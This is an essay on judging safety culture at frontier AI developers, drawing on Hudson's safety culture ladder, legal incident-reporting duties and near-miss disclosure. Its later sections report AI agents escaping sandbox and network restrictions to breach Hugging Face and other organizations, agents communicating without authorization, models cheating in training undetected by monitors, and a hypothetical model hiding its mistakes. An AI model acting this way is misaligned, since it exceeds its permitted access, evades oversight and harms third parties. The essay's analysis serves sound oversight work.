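# Signs of a proactive safety culture at frontier AI developers, beyond compliance with their own frameworks

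## The safety culture ladder and where safety frameworks sit on it

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats risk when no rule settles the matter. The idea began in the nuclear industry and later spread to oil and gas, aviation, construction and healthcare. It applies in the same way to frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities in a model to tests and safeguards. Outsiders can check, at least roughly, whether a developer follows its own framework. It is harder to tell whether the developer also looks for dangers that its framework leaves out, which is a matter of culture. Industrial safety researchers have a scale for safety culture, usually drawn as a ladder,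 though they disagree about how much to rely on it.

### From Chernobyl to five stages

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group introduced the term "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals that ensure nuclear safety issues come first and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, a 2025 review by Curti, Gallo and colleagues, quotes this definition.

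That description of a good safety culture doesn't help anyone recognize one. Barry Turner and Nick Pidgeon made this complaint early on, arguing that it was not enough to point to safety culture as a cause of Chernobyl and that researchers had to work out what a good one consists of. *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) reproduces the passage.

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organizations into three types by how they handle information, above all bad news. *Safety Culture*, Patrick Hudson's paper for a 1999 workshop, describes the three types. In a pathological organization, people hide information and managers "shoot" the messenger. In a bureaucratic organization, managers tolerate the messenger but may ignore the message, each department is responsible for its own area, and new ideas mostly cause problems. In a generative organization, people look for information,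 managers train staff to bring it to them, and failures lead to inquiries. In Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, Westrum gives the rescue of Apollo 13 as an example of a generative response, and the fumbling that led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia as an example of bureaucracy at its worst.

Hudson, a Leiden University researcher who worked closely with Shell, extended the three types to five with Westrum's help. He renamed the bureaucratic type "calculative" and added a reactive stage below it and a proactive stage above it. According to *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, a 2018 review by Goncalves Filho and Waterson, the additions allowed finer distinctions and used words that oil workers already knew.

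| Stage | Attitude to safety | What happens to information |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Workers cause accidents; the aim is not to get caught | Nobody asks, and the company collects only what the law requires |
| Reactive | Safety matters after an accident | Management demands data on failures and denies problems until it has no choice |
| Calculative | Management systems take care of the hazards | Many statistics travel up to management, and little comes back down |
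| Proactive | The systems work, and people go after what they still miss | Managers go out and ask, and feedback runs both ways |
| Generative | Safety is part of how the work gets done | Staff keep themselves informed and demand what they need to prevent problems |

Hudson thinks no organization can skip the calculative stage, because a proactive organization still needs the systems that a calculative one builds. He writes that "safety culture" refers to "formal and superficial structures" up to and including the calculative stage, and that an organization has a culture of safety only above that stage.

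### One odd reading, handled five ways

In a hypothetical case, a technician at a gas plant notices that a pressure gauge drifts upward for a few minutes each morning and then settles. She reports the drift even though the reading never leaves the permitted range.

When a worker raises a concern about a gauge, her supervisor in a pathological company tells her to get on with her work. In a reactive company, management does nothing unless a pipe bursts, and then it rewrites the gauge procedure and looks for someone to blame.

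In a calculative company, a worker reports a reading by filling in a form. A safety adviser enters it in the incident database, finds that the reading is within the permitted range and closes the entry. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the worker hears nothing more about her report. At the end of the quarter, headquarters counts it among several hundred others and may well take the high total as a sign of health.

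A proactive company has the same form and the same database. The difference is that her supervisor comes to look at the gauge and asks what else changes in the morning. Someone checks whether other gauges drift too, and whether the engineers who set the permitted range had slow drift in mind at all. Suppose a valve sticks in the cold. The company repairs the valve, then asks why its monitoring would never have found the fault, changes the monitoring and tells the technician what came of her report. (In a generative company she and her crew would run most of that inquiry themselves.)

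An outsider who saw only the paperwork would find a report and a closed entry at both of the last two companies. The difference between the two stages is clear from the mottos Hudson gives them in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*. The calculative motto is "we have systems in place to manage all hazards", while the proactive one is "we work on the problems that we still find", which implies that the systems do not manage every hazard.

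Hudson offers a more practical test in *Moving up the Culture Ladder*, a talk for Safe Work Australia. A safety process is first in place, then in operation, then effective and finally permanent, and each step moves an organization up one stage. He describes a national aviation bureau that set up a confidential reporting scheme, received two reports in its first year and passed its audit, although the scheme was hardly in operation. On Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, reporting was in full operation but not effective. About 110 people on board handed in more than 100 safety cards a day, "not that it helped". Hudson considers an incident database effective if its contents can surprise the managers who read them and change where they spend money. A database used only to supply figures for the quarterly report or justify decisions after the event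 has stopped at the calculative stage.

### What a safety framework contains

Developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. METR is a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was the first to propose such policies. The frameworks vary in detail and developers keep revising them, but their basic structure has four parts.

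The first part is a threshold, a level of capability at which a model could help cause severe harm. Developers derive thresholds from threat models, which are plausible routes from a capability to a catastrophe. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. The second part is an evaluation, a test or set of tests that shows whether a model has reached the threshold. Seven of the twelve companies say they try to draw out a model's full abilities in these tests, since a test that failed to do so would understate the danger.

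A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards, which may protect its weights (the trained numbers needed to run a copy) or restrict what users can get from it. OpenAI's "High" level requires safeguards before release, and its "Critical" level also requires them during development. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Someone must also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. All twelve frameworks provide for some accountability, such as oversight by a board or an outside party. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models.

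Much of this resembles Shell's process for managing hazards in the 1990s. Hudson describes four steps: identify the hazards, assess how serious they are, manage them, and plan how to recover if control is lost. Threat models, evaluations and safeguards correspond closely to the first three. Recovery is not a separate item among the nine elements that METR found to be common, though that may be an accident of METR's classification. Some of Shell's people had argued that good enough management made recovery plans unnecessary, and Hudson came to regard that belief as a sign of a culture that was calculative at best.

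Keeping to a framework therefore fits the calculative description well. The developer starts from a list of hazards, measures against a limit and applies a stated remedy if the limit is exceeded. Below the limit it has met its obligation, just as the technician's gauge was within its permitted range. A developer can also comply fully with a framework that omits a hazard. In December 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), but neither was among the threat models that METR recorded for Anthropic and OpenAI. In Hudson's sequence, publishing a framework puts a process in place and running the evaluations on schedule puts it in operation, but an outsider can't tell from either step whether a result has ever surprised anyone.

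Frameworks are forward-looking by design, because developers write the thresholds and plan the safeguards before any model has caused the harm in question. This makes these developers different from the calculative companies Hudson knew, which worked mainly from past accidents, but only for hazards that somebody has already written down. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, stresses that nobody can anticipate every scenario in which AI could cause harm, or every capability that might enable one, and that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. A proactive developer would therefore also search for hazards that its framework doesn't list.

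Hudson calls the technical steps and procedures of the calculative stage necessary but not sufficient for a safety culture, so having a framework is not a bad sign. A developer that follows its framework might be calculative, proactive or generative, and telling which requires other evidence.

### How researchers built the ladder, and whether it predicts accidents

The ladder grew out of work with the oil industry. *Hearts and Minds Programmes the Road Map to Improved HSE Culture* (Holstvoogd, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2006) describes Shell's collaboration with the universities of Leiden, Manchester and Aberdeen on accident prevention and human behavior. Most of the paper's authors were Shell staff, though Hudson, a co-author, was not. His 1999 paper already contained a grid of descriptions for the five stages. Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Hudson then built a fuller version, published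 in 2006, from the existing literature and interviews with oil and gas executives. It briefly describes each aspect of safety work at each stage. The aspects include accident investigation, hazard reporting and contractor management, so a user can look up what a calculative accident investigation looks like, for example.

The grid began with the views of executives, who have a stake in the subject. The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* notes that research consistently finds executives see their organization's safety culture as stronger than middle managers and front-line staff do. That bias need not carry over in full to the grid, since describing five stages is different from judging one's own firm. *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity* (Hudson, Parker and Lawrie, 2006) examined how employees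 saw the grid.

Interviews of this kind can show how experienced people in an industry distinguish better safety cultures from worse ones, but not whether companies on the higher stages have fewer accidents. The accident figures Hudson presents are suggestive at most. Lost-time injuries per hour worked fell markedly across the oil and gas industry between 1985 and 1999, and Shell, which had been no better than average before 1985, improved as it introduced systematic safety management. Hudson says the effect of the systems can be inferred from the figures but not proven, and that in one company a considerable part of the drop came from moving injured workers to restricted duties, so that fewer injuries counted as lost time. The figures also concern the introduction of management systems, which is the step into the calculative stage, so they provide little evidence about the step beyond it.

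Later reviews have not filled the gap. Goncalves Filho and Waterson examined 41 publications on maturity models, the general name for ladders of this type. Of these, 28 used levels derived from Westrum's model. Eighteen of the 41 reported no check of reliability (whether repeated use gives consistent results) or validity (whether the tool measures what it should). Only one reported how it had assessed reliability and all four kinds of validity that the reviewers considered, and none of those four kinds tests whether a company's stage predicts its later accidents. The reviewers also cite a study by Stian Antonsen, who compared a questionnaire-style description of the safety culture on a Norwegian oil platform with a qualitative one. The two differed so much that he doubted whether such assessments could predict anything.

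The newer literature is no more reassuring. Curti and colleagues found twelve new models in studies published from 2021 to early 2024, of which five had been tested for reliability and two had undergone validation. The models mostly scored factors such as leadership, communication and training, and seldom used accident statistics. *Safety culture* (Bisbey et al., 2019) calls the broader link between safety culture and safety outcomes "largely inconsistent". The ladder can be useful for AI developers as a description of how organizations behave when something looks slightly wrong, but given this evidence, a company's place on it should not be read as an estimate of how likely the company is to have an accident.

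### Objections to the ladder

Goncalves Filho and Waterson compare the ladder to "Whig" history, which presents the past as steady progress toward enlightenment. In practice, attitudes to safety improve and slip back, sometimes within a short time. The stages are idealized snapshots, with no theory of what moves an organization from one to the next. *Health and safety maturity in project business cultures* (2012), a study of seven project businesses, also questions whether progress toward a "safety culture" is linear. The safety researcher Andrew Hale said in 2006 that the field knew little or nothing about whether or how a company can climb the scale.

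Defenders can answer that the ladder was never mainly a measuring instrument. Goncalves Filho and Waterson suggest that its value may lie in the process of using it, when managers and workers argue about where they stand and decide what to change. This defense is sensible for a company that wants to improve, but it is less useful to an outsider who wants to grade one. Grading is the use with the weakest evidence, and the same reviewers warn that published comparisons give companies a reason to game the result. An outsider can judge the particular behaviors in the grid more reliably than an overall stage.

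Looking at particular behaviors also helps with the complaint that a company can be at several stages at once. Hudson's own examples support the complaint. He writes that occupational health at Shell remained the "runt of the litter" until about 1998, long after safety was being managed systematically. He also describes a very advanced Australian coal mine whose new foreign owner ordered it to adopt the owner's processes, which performed worse elsewhere. The miners quietly carried on as before. The natural response is to judge teams and aspects of the work separately. The Keil Centre in Edinburgh, which developed a rival five-level model, assesses one site, department or team at a time. An AI developer could likewise be proactive about biological misuse and calculative about the security of its own test environments, and one label for the whole company would hide that difference.

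Hudson agrees that organizations can slip back down the ladder. His account of organizational change borrows from research on people giving up smoking, in which relapse is normal. A champion of safety may leave with nobody taking over, or a setback may send managers back to methods that worked before. The people involved may not notice the decline. Every organization above the pathological stage says it values safety highly, and it keeps saying so while its habits get worse, which is a good reason to give little weight to mission statements when judging a company.

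Hudson warns that success can set back organizations on the border between the calculative and proactive stages. Their results improve, and then management "take their eyes off the ball" and cut back the effort because the problem seems solved. He classes this as a return to reactive behavior, since attention once again depends on recent accidents. He recommends chronic unease, the habit of treating a long period without accidents as a reason to ask what everyone has missed. This is hard to sustain, partly because a team that performs well loses the senior attention that helped it do so. His example is the Nut Island sewage works in Massachusetts, which went from being among the best of its kind to pumping raw sewage into the sea off Boston.

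## How to tell a voluntary safety act from compliance

An outsider who judges particular behaviors still has to decide how much each one proves. Suppose a developer publishes an account of a test in which its model got around a restriction. The developer may go looking for such failures and make a habit of discussing them. It may also have had a legal duty to report this one and a press office that made the best of it. A voluntary safety act is a safety measure that no framework, law, contract or outside exposure required at the time. Five questions help an assessor to recognize one and to decide how much weight it deserves:

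1. Did a framework, a law or a contract require the act?
2. Did the developer act before outsiders found out?
3. What did the act cost?
4. Has the developer repeated it?
5. Can outsiders verify it?

### What each answer changes

If a rule required the act, a developer at the calculative stage would probably have done the same, so the act shows compliance at most. Some rules, though, leave developers room to do more than the minimum. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to describe how they assess dangerous capabilities but lets them choose the method (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer that meets this requirement with unusually thorough tests has gone beyond it. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and count a required act as voluntary. Contracts with cloud providers, governments and insurers are mostly private, and one of them may require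 what looks like a free choice. An act can also look voluntary when the law requiring it has passed but not yet taken effect, but a developer that builds a reporting system two months before the deadline is just preparing to comply.

A disclosure is better evidence of a proactive safety culture if the developer could have kept quiet, because almost any company will say something once a victim, a journalist or a regulator knows about a failure. An assessor should check this first for the model failures that developers disclosed in 2026. Publication dates can mislead in both directions. A company that hears a newspaper is preparing a story may publish the day before and appear to have volunteered the information. Another may hold its account back for a month while it closes a security hole, and appear to have been forced to disclose if a reporter publishes first. The assessor needs to know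 when the company decided to disclose and what it thought outsiders knew by then, which usually only internal records can show.

Sacrifice helps distinguish a voluntary act from compliance, because a calculative company does what the rules require and has little reason to do more. When a developer gives up revenue or computing power that no rule asked for, compliance doesn't explain the act. But the developer usually supplies the estimate of what it gave up. Postponing a release sacrifices little if the model was late anyway, and good press may make up for some of the loss. Acts that take little effort can also come from a good culture. The supervisor who went to look at the technician's drifting gauge spent perhaps ten minutes on it. Her visit is what a proactive company does, but it would be weak evidence to an outsider because any company could do the same for show.

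A single act may be the work of one determined manager. It may also be single only because the occasion for it arose once. If the developer does the same thing again after that manager has left, or during a hard-fought product launch, habit is a more likely explanation. But a repeated act tends to become a procedure, which a company can follow without much thought. The developer may even write the act into its framework, after which every repetition counts as compliance. That is usually good for safety, though it's slightly unfair that the developer gets less credit for it.

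Verification matters because claiming to have done something is much easier than doing it. California's SB 53 gives developers' claims some backing because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. An assessor who accepts only what outsiders can check will also lean toward acts that leave a public trace, and the supervisor's visit to the gauge would leave none. Even when an act is well documented, it may be impossible to document the motive.

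The answers about rules and outside exposure determine whether the act was voluntary. The other three affect how strong the evidence is, so the five answers shouldn't be added up into a score. For example, an act that the law required is still compliance, even if it is well documented and the developer gave up a lot to do it.

### How far an act should change an assessor's mind

The likelihood ratio makes this weighing explicit. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the developer is proactive, divided by the probability of seeing it if the developer is calculative. An assessor starts with some odds that the developer is proactive and multiplies them by the ratio:

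$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{proactive})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{calculative})}$$

The numbers in this example are invented, and for simplicity they ignore the other three stages of the ladder. Suppose an assessor initially gives a developer a 20% chance of being proactive and an 80% chance of being calculative. The developer then voluntarily publishes a near-miss, a failure that could have caused harm but didn't. The assessor guesses that a proactive developer would have a 60% chance of doing this, and a calculative one a 30% chance.

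In a hypothetical group of 100 such developers, 20 are proactive, and 12 of those publish. The other 80 are calculative, and 24 of those publish. So 12 of the 36 developers that publish are proactive, and learning that a developer publishes raises the assessor's estimate that it is proactive from 20% to 33%. The likelihood ratio is 2, because proactive developers publish at twice the rate of calculative ones (60% versus 30%).

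Now suppose the evidence is that the developer reviewed its framework within the past year, which SB 53 requires of large developers. The probability of a review might be 0.9 for a proactive developer and 0.8 for a calculative one. Eighteen proactive and 64 calculative developers would then have done the review, so 22% of the developers that did it would be proactive. The estimate hardly changes because calculative developers are almost as likely as proactive ones to do the review. People who are impressed by such evidence have usually forgotten to ask whether a mediocre developer would do the same.

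A missed review is more informative than a completed one. Two of the 20 proactive developers and 16 of the 80 calculative ones would have skipped it, so the estimated chance that a developer is proactive falls to 2 in 18, or 11%, after a missed review. Required acts are therefore useful mostly for marking a developer down. This works only if the assessor would have heard about the review had it taken place. Otherwise, the developer may have carried out a review that doesn't appear in the public record.

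Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers, and the estimate is sensitive to them. If a calculative developer would publish the near-miss with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3, the estimate reaches only 23%. So the percentage isn't trustworthy, but two assessors who disagree can use the method to find out which probability they disagree about.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that for a developer of a given type, one act doesn't make the other more or less likely. Suppose a developer pauses a training run and publishes a report on why, and each act alone has a ratio of 2. Multiplying gives 4, which would raise the 20% estimate to 50%. But both acts may have been decided at the same meeting after an alarming test. If any developer that paused would also have had to publish its reasons, the report adds no evidence, and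 the estimate should stay at the 33% that the pause alone supports.

The assessor should ask how probable the report was once the pause had happened. If that probability is 0.9 for a proactive developer and 0.8 for a calculative one, the two acts together raise the estimate to 36%. The assessor should treat a press release, a blog post and a conference talk about the same pause in the same way, since it is safer to group acts that share a cause than to count each one as separate evidence.

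### What the law already requires

An assessor has to know which duties bind every large developer, because evidence of meeting them tends to have a likelihood ratio close to 1. As of early October 2026, the main texts are three American state laws and a European code. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and amendments to it on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

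All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They also share a definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both use California's term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

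- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm (the laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident);
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
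- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring.

Only the deception clause covers near-misses, because the others require actual harm. Even then, the deception must occur outside a test designed to bring it out, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge. Most near-misses therefore seem to fall outside the definition. For example, a thief might copy a model's weights and do nothing with them. A filter against questions about biological weapons might fail for a week in which nobody asks one. A model might leave its test environment through a configuration error rather than deception. On a natural reading, a developer would not have to report any of these as a critical safety incident, so reporting one would go beyond the three state laws.

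| Text | Deadline for reporting incidents | Duties toward staff who raise concerns | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Anonymous internal channel with monthly updates; no retaliation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | None in the act | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Much the same as in California | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties on January 1, 2028 |
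| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Part of "healthy risk culture" under Measure 8.3 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states cut the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

These reports go to governments and aren't public. All three states exempt them from public-records laws, and state officials are due to begin publishing anonymized totals in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A developer that files a mandatory report and also publishes a full account therefore does more than these laws require, although other rules, such as those on data breaches, may require some of that account.

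The staff provisions in California and Illinois are fairly narrow. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company must let these employees anonymously report, through an internal channel, either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. It must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Both states bar developers from punishing covered staff for taking such concerns to the authorities or to a manager who can act on them. The provisions don't protect disclosures to journalists. A developer does more than they require if it opens its channel to every employee and contractor, or to concerns well short of catastrophe.

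Developers of general-purpose AI can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains this choice, gives the dates in the table, and notes that models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The legal minimum thus depends on what a developer has signed and how old its models are.

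Signatories must look for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. After their first report, they must update the authorities every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists these duties and adds that each report must describe the harm and the people affected. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition leaves out most near-misses, though a serious security breach is probably an exception.

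Measure 8.3 is unusual because it obliges signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives the examples of regularly telling staff about the whistleblower policy and letting them challenge decisions. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, mentions leaders who set the tone, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and internal reporting channels that staff use and managers respond to. Several of these practices would fit Hudson's description of the proactive stage. But when a signatory announces that it has adopted them, it is partly reporting compliance.

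### Why the baseline moves

Developers' safety frameworks show how quickly a voluntary act can become a duty. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, the major developers had already begun publishing frameworks voluntarily. The law then required large developers to publish and follow one, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Publishing a framework therefore went beyond the law in 2023 but is a legal requirement for large developers in 2026. The anonymous reporting channel also went from voluntary to required on January 1, 2026. Early adopters still deserve credit for moving first, though evidence from 2023 is becoming dated.

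The legal minimum can also rise without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets New York's regulator consider further reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the state law's definitions of frontier models and developers. An assessor should therefore record the date of each act and compare the act with the rules in force on that date.

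Developers write part of the baseline themselves, and they can lower it. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its progress outran its ability to put the necessary safeguards in place, with no exception for what competitors were doing. Version 3.0, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

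Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The argument is serious, although external raters have criticized weakened pledges. Whether or not Anthropic was right, the change affects how an assessor should interpret a later pause.

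Suppose Anthropic's safeguards for a new model aren't ready, a rival is close behind, and Anthropic pauses. In January 2026, its own policy would have required the pause. If the probability that a developer makes a required pause is 0.9 with a proactive safety culture and 0.8 without one (both numbers are invented), the pause raises an assessor's estimate that Anthropic has such a culture from 20% to 22%. In March 2026, the policy no longer requires the pause, so the same act looks voluntary. With invented probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, it raises the estimate from 20% to 33%. The estimate ends up eleven points higher for the same pause, apparently because Anthropic weakened its policy.

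The larger figure is reasonable for the pause alone, because a developer that pauses without an obligation has done something less expected, but it is a mistake to leave out the loosening. If a calculative developer were twice as likely as a proactive one to drop such a pledge, the change alone would lower the estimate from 20% to 11%, and the later pause would only bring it back to 20%. Someone who accepts Anthropic's argument will reply that a proactive developer might well have made the same change, which puts the ratio for the loosening near 1 and leaves the pause's effect on the estimate intact. In either case, the assessor needs the old versions of the framework as well as the current one.

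California law now makes it harder for large developers to loosen their frameworks quietly. A large developer in the state that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Because the justification is required, an assessor shouldn't count it as voluntary candor. The law may also lead developers to promise less in their frameworks, since they can be fined for breaking them. A developer could put its more ambitious promises in a separate policy, and it's unclear whether breaking those would bring a penalty.

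### When developers know the indicators

Everything so far assumes that developers don't adjust their behavior to the assessor, but the indicators are public, and a developer that wants a good reputation can look them up. In the earlier example, the probability of publishing a near-miss was 0.6 for proactive developers and 0.3 for calculative ones. Once customers and journalists treat such disclosures as a mark of good culture, calculative developers will start to make them too. If their probability rises to 0.55, publication raises the estimate that a developer is proactive from 20% to only 21%, even though proactive developers behave exactly as before.

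Measure 8.3 may speed this up. METR's (2025) framework outline, which is based on the Code, has a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. A developer that follows such an outline will describe its culture in writing, and a competent compliance team can write a good description whatever the culture is like. Counting how often staff use a reporting channel doesn't solve the problem, because the count would have looked excellent on Deepwater Horizon.

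A better defense against companies rehearsing for an indicator is to look for evidence that is hard to fake. A calculative developer can easily produce a near-miss report, but is less willing to produce one that embarrasses a senior manager or leads it to cancel a product. An assessor can also use Hudson's test for an incident database, which is to ask which report last surprised the managers and what they spent money on as a result. A company that has rehearsed may have a long list of reports but be unable to answer these questions well.

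When companies adopt safety practices just to impress raters, they weaken the evidence about their safety culture more than they weaken safety itself. An engineer may still use a reporting channel to report a real fault, even if the company opened it purely for the ratings. It therefore makes sense for governments to require practices that assessors once valued as voluntary signs, even though each new requirement leaves assessors with less evidence.

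## Voluntary disclosure of near-misses

A near-miss has the same causes as an accident but does no harm, so an industry that collects reports of near-misses can find a fault before it kills anyone. American aviation learned this in December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 misread an approach to Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines' pilots.

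### How aviation collects near-misses

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which has no power to punish them, collect the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

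People who report get limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it. If the agency learns of the violation another way, it can still record it, but it imposes no fine or suspension as long as the person reported within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has a clean record for the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

At NASA, analysts with experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics read the report and may phone the reporter for details. They remove identifying details and return the slip with the reporter's name as proof of filing. If the report describes an ongoing hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. NASA adds many of the reports to a public database and describes the instructive ones in a newsletter.

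Disclosing near-misses is riskier for AI developers than for airlines. An anonymous report about a chart doesn't lose an airline any customers, but a developer's published account carries its name. Staff who notice a problem usually have to report it to their own employer. The closest equivalent to NASA's role in aviation is much smaller. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two cases that companies shared anonymously during an assessment in February and March 2026. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026, thinks developers should borrow more from older industries. In an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, he wrote that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making airplanes fly safely.

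### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of reports depends on two things that outsiders can't see separately:

$$\text{reports} = \text{near-misses} \times \text{share reported}$$

The number of near-miss reports depends on both how many near-misses occur and what share of them people report. Suppose an airline's crews have 1,000 near-misses one year and report 10% of them, then have 500 the next year and report 40%. Reports double from 100 to 200, although flying has become safer. Reports would also double if crews kept reporting 10% and near-misses rose to 2,000. NASA therefore warns users of its database not to infer from it how common a problem is.

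The share of AI near-misses that gets reported depends on developers' ability to detect them as well as their willingness to disclose them. A model can work on a task for hours and leave a record too long for anyone to read, so developers use other models to search the records for misbehavior. A developer will find more near-misses as soon as it installs a better monitor or runs more tests.

One way to tell whether incidents are becoming more common or just better reported is to use the same detection method throughout. OpenAI did this when it investigated the Hugging Face breach, the most serious of the 2026 incidents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company ran monitors over the records of a whole training run and found that unauthorized communication between agents (copies of a model, each working through a task on its own) became more common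 as training went on. If the monitors treated early and late records alike, better reporting can't explain the rise. OpenAI had tuned the monitors with hindsight, which raises the number of cases they find but probably not the rate of increase.

An outsider without access to the records can compare the growth of minor and serious reports. People tend to report frightening events even in a bad culture, so when staff become more willing to speak up, minor reports should increase faster than serious ones. If serious reports increase just as fast, safety has probably got worse.

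### Which failures would have surfaced anyway

When a failure affects someone outside the developer, that person or company can reveal it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, publicly disclosed an intrusion into its systems on July 16, 2026, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A developer in that position has little control over whether the public learns of the event, but it can choose how much to explain.

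An internal near-miss may leave no trace outside the developer's own logs. For example, if a model in training writes itself a note about hiding its mistakes, the developer can delete the model without disclosing the incident, and no customer or journalist will know.

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents posted messages on a dormant German wiki for software developers. This did little obvious damage, but it left public traces, which someone eventually found.

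The table gives the 2026 cases with the clearest dates, in the order in which they became public.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who spoke first | Causes and remedies given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, though a team saw warning signs in late May | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face | Models learned to cheat in training, and monitors did not cover the tests; OpenAI tightened isolation, monitoring and escalation |
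| OpenAI takes an internal model offline | Before July 20 | Before July 20 | July 20 | OpenAI | Evaluations had missed the behavior; OpenAI built new safeguards |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | Second half of July, in a review | July 30 | Anthropic | Misconfigured test environments; Anthropic reviewed its tests |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | Spring | Before September | September 4 | Outside researchers | OpenAI promised a framework for disclosure |
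| OpenAI publishes six misalignment reports | From October 2025 | The dated ones between May 25 and August 9 | September 16 | OpenAI | Controls were too weak and capabilities grew faster than expected; OpenAI adopted the framework |

The Hugging Face breach began as a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions and together broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

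Anthropic found its three cases in a review it started because of the Hugging Face breach, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Claude models had reached the open internet from badly configured security tests and gained access to real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest case to April.

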